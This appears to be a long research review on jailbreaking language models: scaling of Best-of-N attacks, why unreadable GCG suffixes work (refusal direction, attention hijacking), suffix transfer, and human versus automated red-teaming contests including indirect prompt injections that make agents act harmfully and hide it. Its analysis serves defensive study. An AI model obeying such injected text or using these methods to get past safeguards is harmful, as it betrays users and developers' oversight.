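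In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue that attacks can move a model from the first case to the second. They sampled many answers to each fixed prompt, with and without an added adversarial text from GCG or Liu's AutoDAN. With Llama 3 8B and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the share of surviving requests fell slowly without the added text and roughly exponentially with a long one. On their account, a strong attack leaves no request with a success probability near zero.

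They support this with a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the output towards unsafe answers. A weak field gives a power law and a strong field gives an exponential, so one mechanism could produce both patterns. The evidence that language models behave this way comes from fitted curves, some of which flattened because of numerical limits once about one request in a thousand survived.

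Biroli disputes both the power law and the exponential. In Biroli's model, each request has a baseline barrier, each random change adds another barrier of random height, and the probability of an unsafe answer falls exponentially with the total height. The resulting spread of success probabilities gives a curve whose exponent grows with the logarithm of N. On Qwen2.5-7B, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, and from 0.13 to 0.65 under a stricter judge.

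According to Biroli, the curve switches to an exponential because the number of test requests is limited. For any finite list of requests, the average of (1 − p)ᴺ is a sum of finitely many exponentials. Once N is large enough, only the hardest request contributes noticeably, and the curve follows that request's exponential. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 test requests, the switch came later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

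The barrier model also extrapolated better than a power law. Biroli fitted it on up to 100 random changes per request and predicted the surviving share for up to 10,000. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2, depending on the language model and the judge. A power law fitted to the same data was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

A fixed exponent now looks doubtful, at least for small open models. The argument about finite lists is arithmetic, so it also applies to the 159 requests used by Hughes and colleagues and the standard sets used by Halder and colleagues. But it doesn't refute the claim that a strong suffix raises the success probability of every request. Biroli tested random noise and says the barrier model does not describe attacks such as GCG. If a suffix makes the hardest requests easier, the exponential will set in earlier on the same list, which is what Halder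 and colleagues observed. Testing a few hundred requests can't show whether a much larger set would contain some on which the suffix has almost no effect.

Biroli's experiments also cover only models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most added noise to the model's numerical representation of the request, although a check with altered spelling on one model gave curves of the same form. For commercial models, the best evidence is the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues, which extend over a single factor of ten.

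### Adversarial inputs or lucky draws?

Hughes and colleagues resent each successful prompt 100 times. On average, the text prompts produced a harmful answer only 30% of the time, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. For text, the rate ranged from 15% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also gave the models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts and asked them to describe each group, but the descriptions revealed no difference between the groups. They concluded that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover reliable harmful patterns.

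A success rate of 30% can still be far above that of a typical draw. Suppose that a request succeeds on 0.1% of attempts. If every altered version had the same 0.1% chance, a version that succeeded once would be no more likely than any other to succeed again. But if one version in 300 worked 30% of the time and the rest never did, the overall rate would still be 0.1%, while a version that succeeded once would work again 30% of the time. In general, the expected success rate on resending is E[p²]/E[p], where p is now the success rate of each altered version of a single request. The more p varies, the further this ratio lies above the average rate.

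A resend rate of 30% would suggest that the search had found something unusual if the request was hard, but not if it was an easy request that succeeds 30% of the time in almost any spelling. The published average mixes easy and hard requests, so we can't tell from it whether the search found anything unusual.

The results at temperature zero are more informative because most of the sampling randomness is gone. Prompts tended either to succeed nearly every time or to fail nearly every time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompts that had succeeded once succeeded again 52% of the time on average, so roughly half of them made a harmful answer the model's default response. Those prompts are adversarial inputs in the full sense, while the others mostly succeeded the first time because of a lucky sample.

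Biroli found more direct evidence that the particular alteration matters. A linear readout of Qwen2.5-3B's internal state before it began to answer explained 69% of the variation in log success rates between versions of the same request. Biroli then adjusted the random noise slightly in the direction that this readout associated with success, which raised the rate from 5.6% to 16.4%. An equal adjustment in the opposite direction lowered it to 2.2%, and random adjustments of similar size had almost no effect. These rates come from the less accurate judge. The stricter judge gave rates about ten times lower, but they moved in the same directions.

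Some random changes are therefore much more effective than others, even though neither a person nor a model can explain why from the text. Calling such a prompt "successful" hides how often it works, which is the most useful fact about it. If testers build a static test from prompts that each worked once and later send each one once to the unchanged model, about 70% will fail. A developer could easily mistake these failures for the effect of a new defence.

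### A limit on selection

The attack chooses one text from at most N independent draws. If a single draw has probability s of belonging to some class of texts, such as those in Latin, then the probability that at least one of N draws belongs to it is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, which is never more than N·s. The chosen text can belong to the class only if at least one draw does, so choosing among N samples raises the probability of any class by at most a factor of N, however the candidates are scored.

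A proposal for safer AI agents rests on the same limit. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, presented in 2016, rank the actions in a source distribution by expected score and pick at random from the top fraction, for example the top 1%. The source might weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them. Taylor worried that an agent that maximizes an imperfect score will find bizarre shortcuts that satisfy the score and defeat its purpose. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that an agent choosing from the top fraction q picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the source does. The expected harm from using the top 1% is therefore at most 100 times that from using the source itself, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.

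Best-of-N sampling with 10,000 attempts can make unreadable text at most 10,000 times as likely as it is in a single sample from the source. The same limit applies to bizarre actions for a quantilizer that picks from the top ten-thousandth of its options.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the source. Agents trained to maximize a flawed score found degenerate solutions, such as leaning forward and falling over in a task meant to reward walking. By staying near the human demonstrations, the quantilizers avoided the strangest of these results. They did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks, but clearly better than plain imitation on only one.

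A second measure of selection pressure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the selected texts, of ln(probability after selection / probability in the source), measured in nats. It is zero if selection changes nothing. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that ln N − (N − 1)/N, which researchers had long used as the exact value for best-of-N sampling, is only an upper bound. The bound is 3.6 nats at N = 100 and 8.2 at N = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in attempts raises it by only 4.6 nats.

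The true divergence can be far below the bound this formula gives. Suppose a source has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one. As N grows, the preferred output becomes almost certain and the divergence approaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is nearly exact when no scores tie and every output is so improbable that the N draws are unlikely to contain any repeats.

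Best-of-N jailbreaking selects less strongly than its limit of 10,000 attempts suggests, because its judge labels each attempt only as a success or a failure, so many attempts tie. The search stops at the first success, so for a request with an average success rate of 1%, it typically ends after about 100 attempts. Even with no limit on attempts, selection can raise the probability of any class of prompts for that request by at most a factor of 100, or 4.6 nats.

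### Garbled proposals, garbled results

The prompts that Best-of-N finds look garbled because the program garbles every request before sending it, and selection only picks among the resulting spellings. Failed candidates therefore look as odd as successful ones, and the first looks as odd as the ten-thousandth.

If the source were fluent prose, the same selection would almost certainly return fluent prose. GCG's suffixes had an average perplexity of about 288,000 in the test by Zhu and colleagues. Suppose the source is a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that writes passages of 20 tokens. Any passage with at least that perplexity under the model has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁹. There are only about 10⁹⁰ possible passages, so the total probability of all such passages is below 10⁻¹⁹. Choosing the best of 10,000 samples would return one of them less than once in 10¹⁵ searches,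 even if the judge always scored gibberish highest.

The limit does much less to rule out text that is merely odd. If one passage in 10,000 from the source is in an unusual dialect or breaks into computer code, raising the probability of such passages by a factor of 10,000 could make them common among the results. Strong selection over prose could therefore favour strange prose, even though it can't produce strings like GCG's.

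Hughes and colleagues suggest selecting among rewordings of a request as future work, but did not test it themselves. The attack that samples prompts from a diffusion model is closer to such a test, and its prompts stayed fluent.

Changing the source of the samples can also greatly reduce how many an attacker needs. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these examples alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, but placing them before the randomly altered requests reduced the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

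### When the source itself changes

The limit of N holds only for independent draws from a fixed source. GCG doesn't meet that condition, because in each of its 500 rounds it chooses among 512 variations on the previous winner. The factor of 512 can therefore apply again in every round, which gives a combined limit of 512⁵⁰⁰. This is far larger than the number of possible 20-token suffixes, and so too large to rule out any suffix. MIRI's summary mentions a related weakness of quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games.

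The limit also fails if the attacker trains the proposer on its own successes. Beirami and colleagues describe a harmless version of this procedure, in which the developers of Llama 2 sampled several answers, kept the best and fine-tuned the model on them. If the trained model reproduced the selected distribution perfectly and the scoring stayed the same, ten rounds of choosing the best of 10 and retraining would have the same effect as choosing the best of 10 billion from the original source. The bound on the divergence would rise from 1.4 nats after the first round to 22 after the tenth. Real training copies the distribution imperfectly, so the actual figure could be lower or higher.

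For an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, the number of attempts is a poor guide to how far its writing could drift from ordinary prose. A penalty on divergence can still limit the drift, though an attacker who doesn't care about readability can leave it out. According to Beirami and colleagues, many training methods in effect maximize the reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their formula for the ideal solution implies that no text becomes more than e^(1/β) times as probable as before. With β at 0.1, that limit is a factor of about 22,000, regardless of the number of training rounds.

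## What a model responds to in text people cannot read

A search over raw tokens returns gibberish because nothing in it rewards readable text. That doesn't explain why a model that learned mostly from human writing responds to gibberish. One hypothesis is that an unreadable string exploits an accident of a single model, such as a chance association between a rare token and a compliant answer. A rival hypothesis is that these strings carry features that models in general use and people don't see. This second hypothesis has a precedent in computer vision. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that different image classifiers tend to learn similar fragile patterns. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools another.

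If unreadable strings exploit quirks of one model, they should fail on others, and developers can learn little from them about readable attacks. The strings should work on other models if they contain features that models share, and a readable text might then exploit the same weakness.

### Meaning that survives garbling

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether an unreadable string can carry an ordinary meaning. For each natural text S, they searched for a string x from which language models could reconstruct S. The search maximized

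Σ log P(S | x, t)

summed over two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and over several instructions t, such as an instruction to translate x into plain language. It started from the words of S in shuffled order with exclamation marks inserted, and then swapped single tokens much as GCG does.

The researchers gave the resulting strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of questions was about invented entities, so the models could not answer from memory. The other contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table shows the five models' average accuracy.

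| Form of the text | Invented entities | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with inserted symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Optimized string | 80% | 54% |

With the optimized strings, the models kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on the invented entities and 61.6% on the arithmetic. The search had not used any of these five models, so the result can't be explained by quirks of one model.

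However, the shuffled words alone preserved about 55% and 30% of normal accuracy, and the optimized strings still contained words from the original text. When Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search, the results were much worse. They also deleted tokens one at a time and found that the original words usually affected the model's final internal state more than the surrounding noise did. The model's representation of a garbled text became more like that of the natural text as it read the question. The models seem to have picked out keywords and used the question to work out how those words fitted together.

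Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. On a mixed set of benchmarks, Llama 3 70B scored 74.8% after this training, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 62.7% when random tokens replaced the instructions, so the garbled versions had kept much of what was useful in the originals. But the search had optimized these strings to preserve a meaning, and a jailbreak suffix has no original text to preserve. The study therefore shows that models tolerate a lot of noise, not that suffixes have a hidden meaning.

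In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) studied strings closer to those used in attacks. They ran GCG on LLaMA 2 and Vicuna to find 20-token prompts that would make the model output a given sentence. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic text.

The successful prompts were fragile. Replacing or removing a single token broke more than 70% of them, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. An ordinary request still works without a comma, so this looks like evidence that the prompts work by accident. But the test was strict, because the model had to reproduce the sentence exactly. A jailbreak succeeds with any harmful answer, so jailbreak suffixes may be less fragile.

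The prompts were also not entirely random. Those for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", although none of the target sentences did. This suggests that the search used the model's learned association between such sentences and Wikipedia. The model's internal states after the prompts formed a separate cluster from its states after random strings. This is weaker evidence of structure than it seems, because Cherepanova and Zou compared the states from which the model predicts its next token. Those states would probably differ between prompts that lead to a coherent sentence and prompts that lead to confusion, regardless of why the prompts worked.

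### Same answer, different units

A model might give the same answer to a readable and an unreadable prompt but compute it differently. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) examined this with prompts for retrieving facts, such as which continent an island is on. They compared sentences written by people with five-token strings found by AutoPrompt, the predecessor of GCG, and with sequences of optimized vectors that correspond to no tokens.

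The human prompts produced the right answer 28.8% of the time on OPT-1.3b, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. The AutoPrompt strings did so 46.1% of the time, although their perplexity was about 75 times as high. The researchers then measured how much two prompts activated the same internal units, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. Two human prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60, but the correlation was only 0.13 when a human prompt was paired with an AutoPrompt string.

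The units most typical of AutoPrompt strings responded to fragments of code, special symbols and some ordinary words. Only four units per model met the criteria for this analysis, so it is weak evidence of what the strings activate. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that training leaves models with separate pathways for unnatural text. The pathways do depend on training, because AutoPrompt found almost no strings that worked when they ran it on untrained copies of the model. Some of the same units were also active across many kinds of facts, which would be surprising if each string exploited a different quirk of the model.

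These results concern base models that developers had not trained to refuse anything, so they can't show how a suffix prevents a refusal. The overlap between human and machine-made prompts tended to be higher in the larger of the two models. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that models might process the two kinds of prompts more similarly as they grow, but two small models are too few to establish a trend.

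### Suffixes that drown out the request

A suffix is universal to the extent that it works on requests other than the one it was optimized for. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to optimize 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, each for a single request. They tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%, even though the search did not select for universality.

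To explain the differences, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism by which a model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A chatbot's software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer begins. In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, and nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the answer had much less effect.

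The reverse test, run on 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same request, gave a matching result. When the researchers copied the attention output at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. These tests are interventions, so they are stronger evidence about causes than a correlation would be.

The next step was to measure how much each part of the input contributes at the last marker. If Y is the total output of attention there and Y_T is the part that comes from a set of tokens T, the dominance of T is

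D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / |Y|²

where the dot multiplies the two vectors. The scores of all tokens add up to one. The GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added texts, including random strings, historical facts, and a human-written jailbreak that orders the model to agree and cooperate. In successful attacks, the harmful request itself contributed very little. The suffix had largely replaced the request as the source of information at the point where the answer begins.

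More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The pattern persisted among attempts that the model refused, so success alone does not explain it. Adding a reward for attention from the markers to the suffix raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11% to 21% on Gemma and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1.

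This mechanism fits neither hypothesis exactly. Every model of this type uses attention, so each may be open to the same kind of attack, but the string that captures attention can depend on one model's weights. The human-written jailbreak worked through the same markers to a lesser degree. The comparison included no long role-play stories, which may work quite differently.

### The refusal direction

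At each token, a model's internal state is a list of numbers, or a vector. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that one direction in this space largely controls whether a model refuses. To find it, researchers average the states that follow harmful requests and subtract the average of those that follow harmless ones:

r = mean state (harmful) − mean state (harmless)

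Let u be r scaled to length one. Adding a multiple of u to the state h makes the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the component along u, by replacing h with h − (u · h)u, makes the model refuse harmful requests less often. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses this method on two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but compares refused with answered prompts instead of harmful with harmless ones.

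Arditi and colleagues added an adversarial suffix that worked on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to 128 harmful requests. The component of the model's activations along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. Random suffixes left it high, so the drop did not come merely from adding text.

One suffix on one model is thin evidence, but Ball and colleagues repeated the measurement on a much larger scale. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and tried every suffix on 100 harmful requests. For each pair of request and suffix, they computed the push, which is how far the suffix moves the state away from refusal:

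push = (state without suffix) · r − (state with suffix) · r

They also measured how far the suffix moved the state in all other directions, and how strongly the request pointed towards refusal before the suffix was added. They then used a regression to estimate how each measure related to success on requests for which the suffix was not optimized. With the other measures at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where how strongly the request originally pointed towards refusal mattered more. A suffix found for one request was not much more likely to work on requests with similar meanings.

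Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2, and the share of pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports a causal role for push, though the gain is small.

Some readable attacks have a similar effect. Plots in *LatentBreak* (2025) show that, in a Mistral and a Qwen model, GCG and AutoDAN both move harmful requests into tight clusters near the harmless ones. Another attack, which replaces words in the request but changes little else, succeeded with hardly any movement. The analysis is visual and preliminary, and GCG and AutoDAN also make the prompt much longer, which might explain part of the shift.

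*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a finer analysis using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, some of them linked to harm or refusal. Harmful requests rephrased to look harmless got past two models 70% of the time. The refusal features barely changed when the rephrasing failed, unlike when it succeeded. The features linked to harm behaved differently in the two models. GCG failed on both models, so the researchers took suffixes from another source.

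Readable jailbreaks and suffixes therefore often both suppress refusal, with at least one apparent exception. This similarity is only weak evidence that they suppress it in the same way. If a model refuses when its state has a large component along r, almost any successful jailbreak must reduce that component. To show that two attacks work in the same way, researchers would have to find common steps earlier in the computation. The attention study comes closer to this, and it found that suffixes and the human-written order to comply differed markedly in strength.

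### From one model to another

Suffixes work on models other than the one that supplied the gradients, but unevenly. In the tests by Ball and colleagues, suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2, which resists attacks better. Push predicted success for transfer from Llama to Qwen. There were too few successes in the other direction for the regression to detect any effect.

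*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) treats successful suffixes as samples from a distribution that a generator can learn. Rajput and Subramanyam trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes found on three open models, then tested its output on models that had contributed no suffixes. When they tried 100 generated suffixes per request, at least one worked for 96% of requests to Llama 2 13B and 45% of requests to GPT-4o. When they tried only one per request, it worked for 5% of requests to Llama 2.

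The successes on new models are evidence that the suffixes don't work purely by accident. Rajput and Subramanyam infer a common adversarial structure, but the number of attempts weakens that inference. A method that works 5% of the time on every request would reach 99% over 100 independent attempts. Best-of-N jailbreaking also reaches high success rates through many attempts, although its random spelling changes involve no learned structure. Testing 100 random suffixes on each of the same requests would give a fairer baseline. About three quarters of the training suffixes also came from one model, so the generator's results are limited evidence of what suffixes for different models have in common.

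The choice of source models also matters. Rajput and Subramanyam tested an older generator on GPT-4o for comparison. It succeeded on 1% of requests when its training suffixes came from Llama 2 alone, and on 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. Overall, these studies suggest that GCG uses whatever lowers the loss, including both quirks of the model it searches on and features that models share. Searching on several models removes some of the quirks and leaves more of the shared features.

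### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of human-written jailbreaks, traces them to two weaknesses of safety training and does not mention internal directions.

Some jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these objectives conflict. For example, a user can order the model to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement. The order looks harmless, so the model's training to follow instructions favors obeying it, and after such an opening a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

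The other weakness is mismatched generalization. A model learns to understand many more kinds of text in its general training than its safety training covers. It may therefore understand a request encoded in Base64 well enough to answer it, but fail to refuse because the request is too unlike its safety training examples.

Both ideas also apply to unreadable suffixes. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its answer by agreeing, the same opening that people request in the human-written order. The search exploits the same conflict between objectives without having to express it in a sentence. The agreeing opening doesn't fully explain the suffixes' effect, though, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many suffixes still raised the success rate when the answer already began with an agreement.

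Mismatched generalization would explain why refusal training does so little against gibberish prompts. Cherepanova and Zou found that toxic sentences were no harder to elicit than harmless ones. On the smaller LLaMA 2 model, GCG succeeded for 55% of the toxic sentences and 40% of those from Wikipedia. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training may not extend to such unusual inputs. But the toxic sentences were also among the most predictable of the four sets, and predictable sentences are easier to elicit. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

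Wei and colleagues explain why training leaves weaknesses, while the refusal direction describes the model's state once an attack has exploited one. The two accounts are compatible. A fictional story and a string of symbols could both lower the refusal component, the story by giving the request an innocent purpose and the string by reducing the request's influence on the model.

### What a shared route would mean for defences

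If every successful attack had to suppress the same internal signal, a defence that acted on internal states could protect that signal without recognizing the attack's wording. Developers could then test the defence with expert-written inputs and expect some of the results to hold for inputs found by optimization. The evidence for a common signal is fairly good for suffixes but patchy for readable jailbreaks, and the word-replacement attack suggests that some inputs may succeed without disturbing the signal much.

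A defence aimed at an earlier step would probably cover fewer attacks. Limiting how much a suffix can dominate the closing markers makes sense against GCG, but it might do little against a story that leaves the request's influence intact and changes how the model interprets it. Attackers can also use the same measurements. Ball and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues each strengthened GCG by adding the internal quantity they had identified to its loss, and an adaptive attacker could also optimize against a defence built on that quantity.

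### The limits of small open models

Researchers need a model's weights to measure its internal states, and the studies that measured them used models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. The newest commercial model tested was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and researchers could examine only its answers.

The results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a suffix that controls the state at the closing markers might determine how the reasoning begins, but the model could still recognize the harmful request later and refuse. Commercial services may also run separate classifiers on inputs and outputs, and pushing the main model away from refusal does not affect those classifiers. Even among small models, the effect of push on the odds of success varied more than tenfold.

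Greater size alone could make a model's safety training more or less effective against unreadable prompts. A larger model may process readable and unreadable prompts more similarly, as the OPT results hint, so robustness to one kind would be more likely to transfer to the other. But it may also understand more kinds of garbled text, which would widen the gap between what it can interpret and what its safety training covers. A developer with access to a frontier model's weights could investigate by collecting readable and unreadable jailbreaks that succeed on the same requests, then testing whether disabling the units that one kind depends on also stops the other.

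## What human experts find and how they compare with automated attackers

Human experts can't follow gradients, but they need far fewer attempts than the 256,000 candidates in a standard GCG run because they choose each one carefully. They know what models tend to obey, guess why the last attempt failed, and write the next one to test that guess. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does, has long depended on such people. They are slow and expensive, so developers would like algorithms to do more of the work, which makes sense only if the algorithms find the same weaknesses.

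### How an expert searches

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Crucible, a public platform where their company, Dreadnode, hosts hacking challenges. A model held a secret string and had instructions never to reveal it. One user proposed a guessing game in which the string was the answer to a riddle and the model had to print only the answer. The model revealed the string on the user's twelfth attempt.

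Some attacks reframe a forbidden act by giving it an innocent purpose. In role-play, that purpose is a story or a character. Obfuscation disguises the request, for example through an encoding or another language. Gradual escalation spreads the request over several messages, each going slightly further than the last. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a public contest, shows a user who takes several turns to get an AI assistant to open and disclose another patient's medical records.

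Experts also learn more from each failure than most algorithms do. GCG gets one number per candidate, while a person reads the whole reply. If a refusal mentions the rule behind it, the attacker knows which rule to work around. Manual sessions in the Crucible logs averaged only eight attempts. The pauses between hand-typed attempts were irregular, which fits with people reading and thinking.

### What 464 people found

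A much larger record of human attacks comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest in late 2025. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models.

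In each scenario, an AI agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting email or reviewing code. The attacker wrote one piece of text that the agent would read, such as the body of a message. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide what had happened in its final reply. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. They competed for $40,000 in prizes.

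About 3.2% of attempts in the contest succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates were much higher when counted by scenario. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label every attempt with strategies from a list of 27. About half of the attempts included a legitimate-sounding reason for the harmful action, and about 40% involved impersonating the user or someone in authority. Encoded or hidden text appeared in 9% and fictional framing in 3%.

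Strategy made surprisingly little difference. The most successful one worked in 4.3% of attempts, not far above the overall average, whereas success rates varied by a factor of 17 across models. The exact wording probably matters more than the general strategy, but we can't be sure from the contest, because participants chose their own targets and usually combined several strategies.

Many of these texts are readable but look more like settings files or system logs than ordinary prose. About 30% of attempts imitated the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, and about 20% used fake markup to make it look as if one part of the agent's input had ended and another had begun. Human-written inputs therefore cover a wider range of text than the stories and pleas of early jailbreaks.

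Fifty participants made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. In the most widely effective template, the attacker told the agent that its surroundings were a simulation with a control panel. One person wrote all 63 successful versions, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

A good human-written attack also tends to keep working. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. The randomly altered text prompts of Hughes and colleagues succeeded again 30% of the time on average, though the models and tasks were different. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus.

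Testers who reuse contest entries need to know which model each entry defeated. Most entries in Dziemian and colleagues' collection had succeeded against the more vulnerable models, so a strong model could do well on it without facing many attacks of the kind that threaten it. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also argues for holding new contests, because real attackers keep adapting their methods to particular targets.

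### Three comparisons with different winners

Three studies have compared people with automated attackers, with mixed results. People did better in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Automation did better in the Crucible data and, by a much larger margin, in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement of an attacker model of the same name.

| Study | Automated attacker | What the rates count | People | Automation |
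|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | One run of an evolutionary search | Scenarios broken, with all participants pooled | 100% | 69% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Scripts that users ran themselves | Pairs of a user and a challenge in which the user solved it | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Red | Scenarios, according to the announcement | 13% | 84% |

The rates in different rows measure different things, so they don't provide a ranking of the four kinds of attacker or show that the rate for people fell from 100% to 13% within a year.

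### A crowd against a single run

Nasr and colleagues' contest drew more than 500 participants. It covered ten models and five defences, and each defended challenge had an undefended version with the same task. Participants saw only pseudonyms for the models and did not know whether a defence was active. The top seven shared $14,600, and whoever wrote the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won another $200.

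The researchers compared the contest participants with their evolutionary search on the 29 scenarios that both had covered. They counted a scenario as a human success if any participant broke it. The search had one run per scenario, with up to 800 queries to the target.

Pooling attempts gives the crowd a large advantage. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%. Repeated runs would help the search too. If it had the same 69% chance on every scenario, two independent runs would break 90% of them and three would break 97%. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect restarts to help considerably.

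The result is much closer when the search is compared with individuals. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. This small sample suggests that one run of the program was roughly as good as one committed contestant. The comparison is still uneven, because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

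The contest's detailed tables give a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 on one travel task, with and without a defence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people succeeded in every scenario. Rounding may have hidden a few successes, or the task may not have been among the 29 scenarios. The results may also differ because the contest required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the comparison with the search required only the attacker's.

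Success rates per attempt are an even less reliable measure of human ability. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, participants succeeded on 9.3% of attempts with no defence and on 23.8% when a filter called PromptGuard screened the text. The filter can hardly have made attacks work better, so the participants or their methods must have differed between the two challenges, perhaps because many people reused an attack that had already worked on the undefended version.

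### Automated attacks in ordinary English

The algorithms in this study found attacks that read much like the human ones. In one that Nasr and colleagues print, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning presents a dangerous request as research for a spy thriller. The evolutionary search produced office-style notes, which often tell an agent that it must send a message or log an event before it can show the user a list of participants.

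The search also tried encodings, foreign languages, poems and fake system logs. In an informal look, the researchers noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. This is plausible because the candidates came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model presumably trained on many descriptions of jailbreaks.

The reinforcement-learning attacker is a stronger test, because training changes the model that proposes attacks and could have moved it away from normal prose. The scores Nasr and colleagues list for it reward progress towards the attacker's goal and include no term for readability. The attacks printed in the paper are still fluent. Training may have been too short to cause much drift, or it may have included a penalty for diverging from the original model. Fluent text may also have been the easiest way to get a high score.

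The number of queries supports the same conclusion. When the evolutionary search succeeded, it first did so after a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. That is much closer to the number a person would make than to the number GCG makes. An attacker can succeed with few candidates if its proposals are already good, and a language model can make good proposals without being an expert in the way a person is.

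### Scripts and persistence on Crucible

Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In most challenges, the user had to extract protected information from a model or make it break an instruction. Under 2% of individual attempts succeeded. The rates in the table are much higher because they count a success whenever a user solved a challenge, however many attempts it took.

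In this study, a case counts as automated if the user ran a script at any point, even if they also worked by hand. These mixed cases made up 187 of the 347 automated cases and succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. The ideas behind the scripts often came from people too. Mulla and colleagues do not report how many scripts used an optimization algorithm and how many just sent variations on a template.

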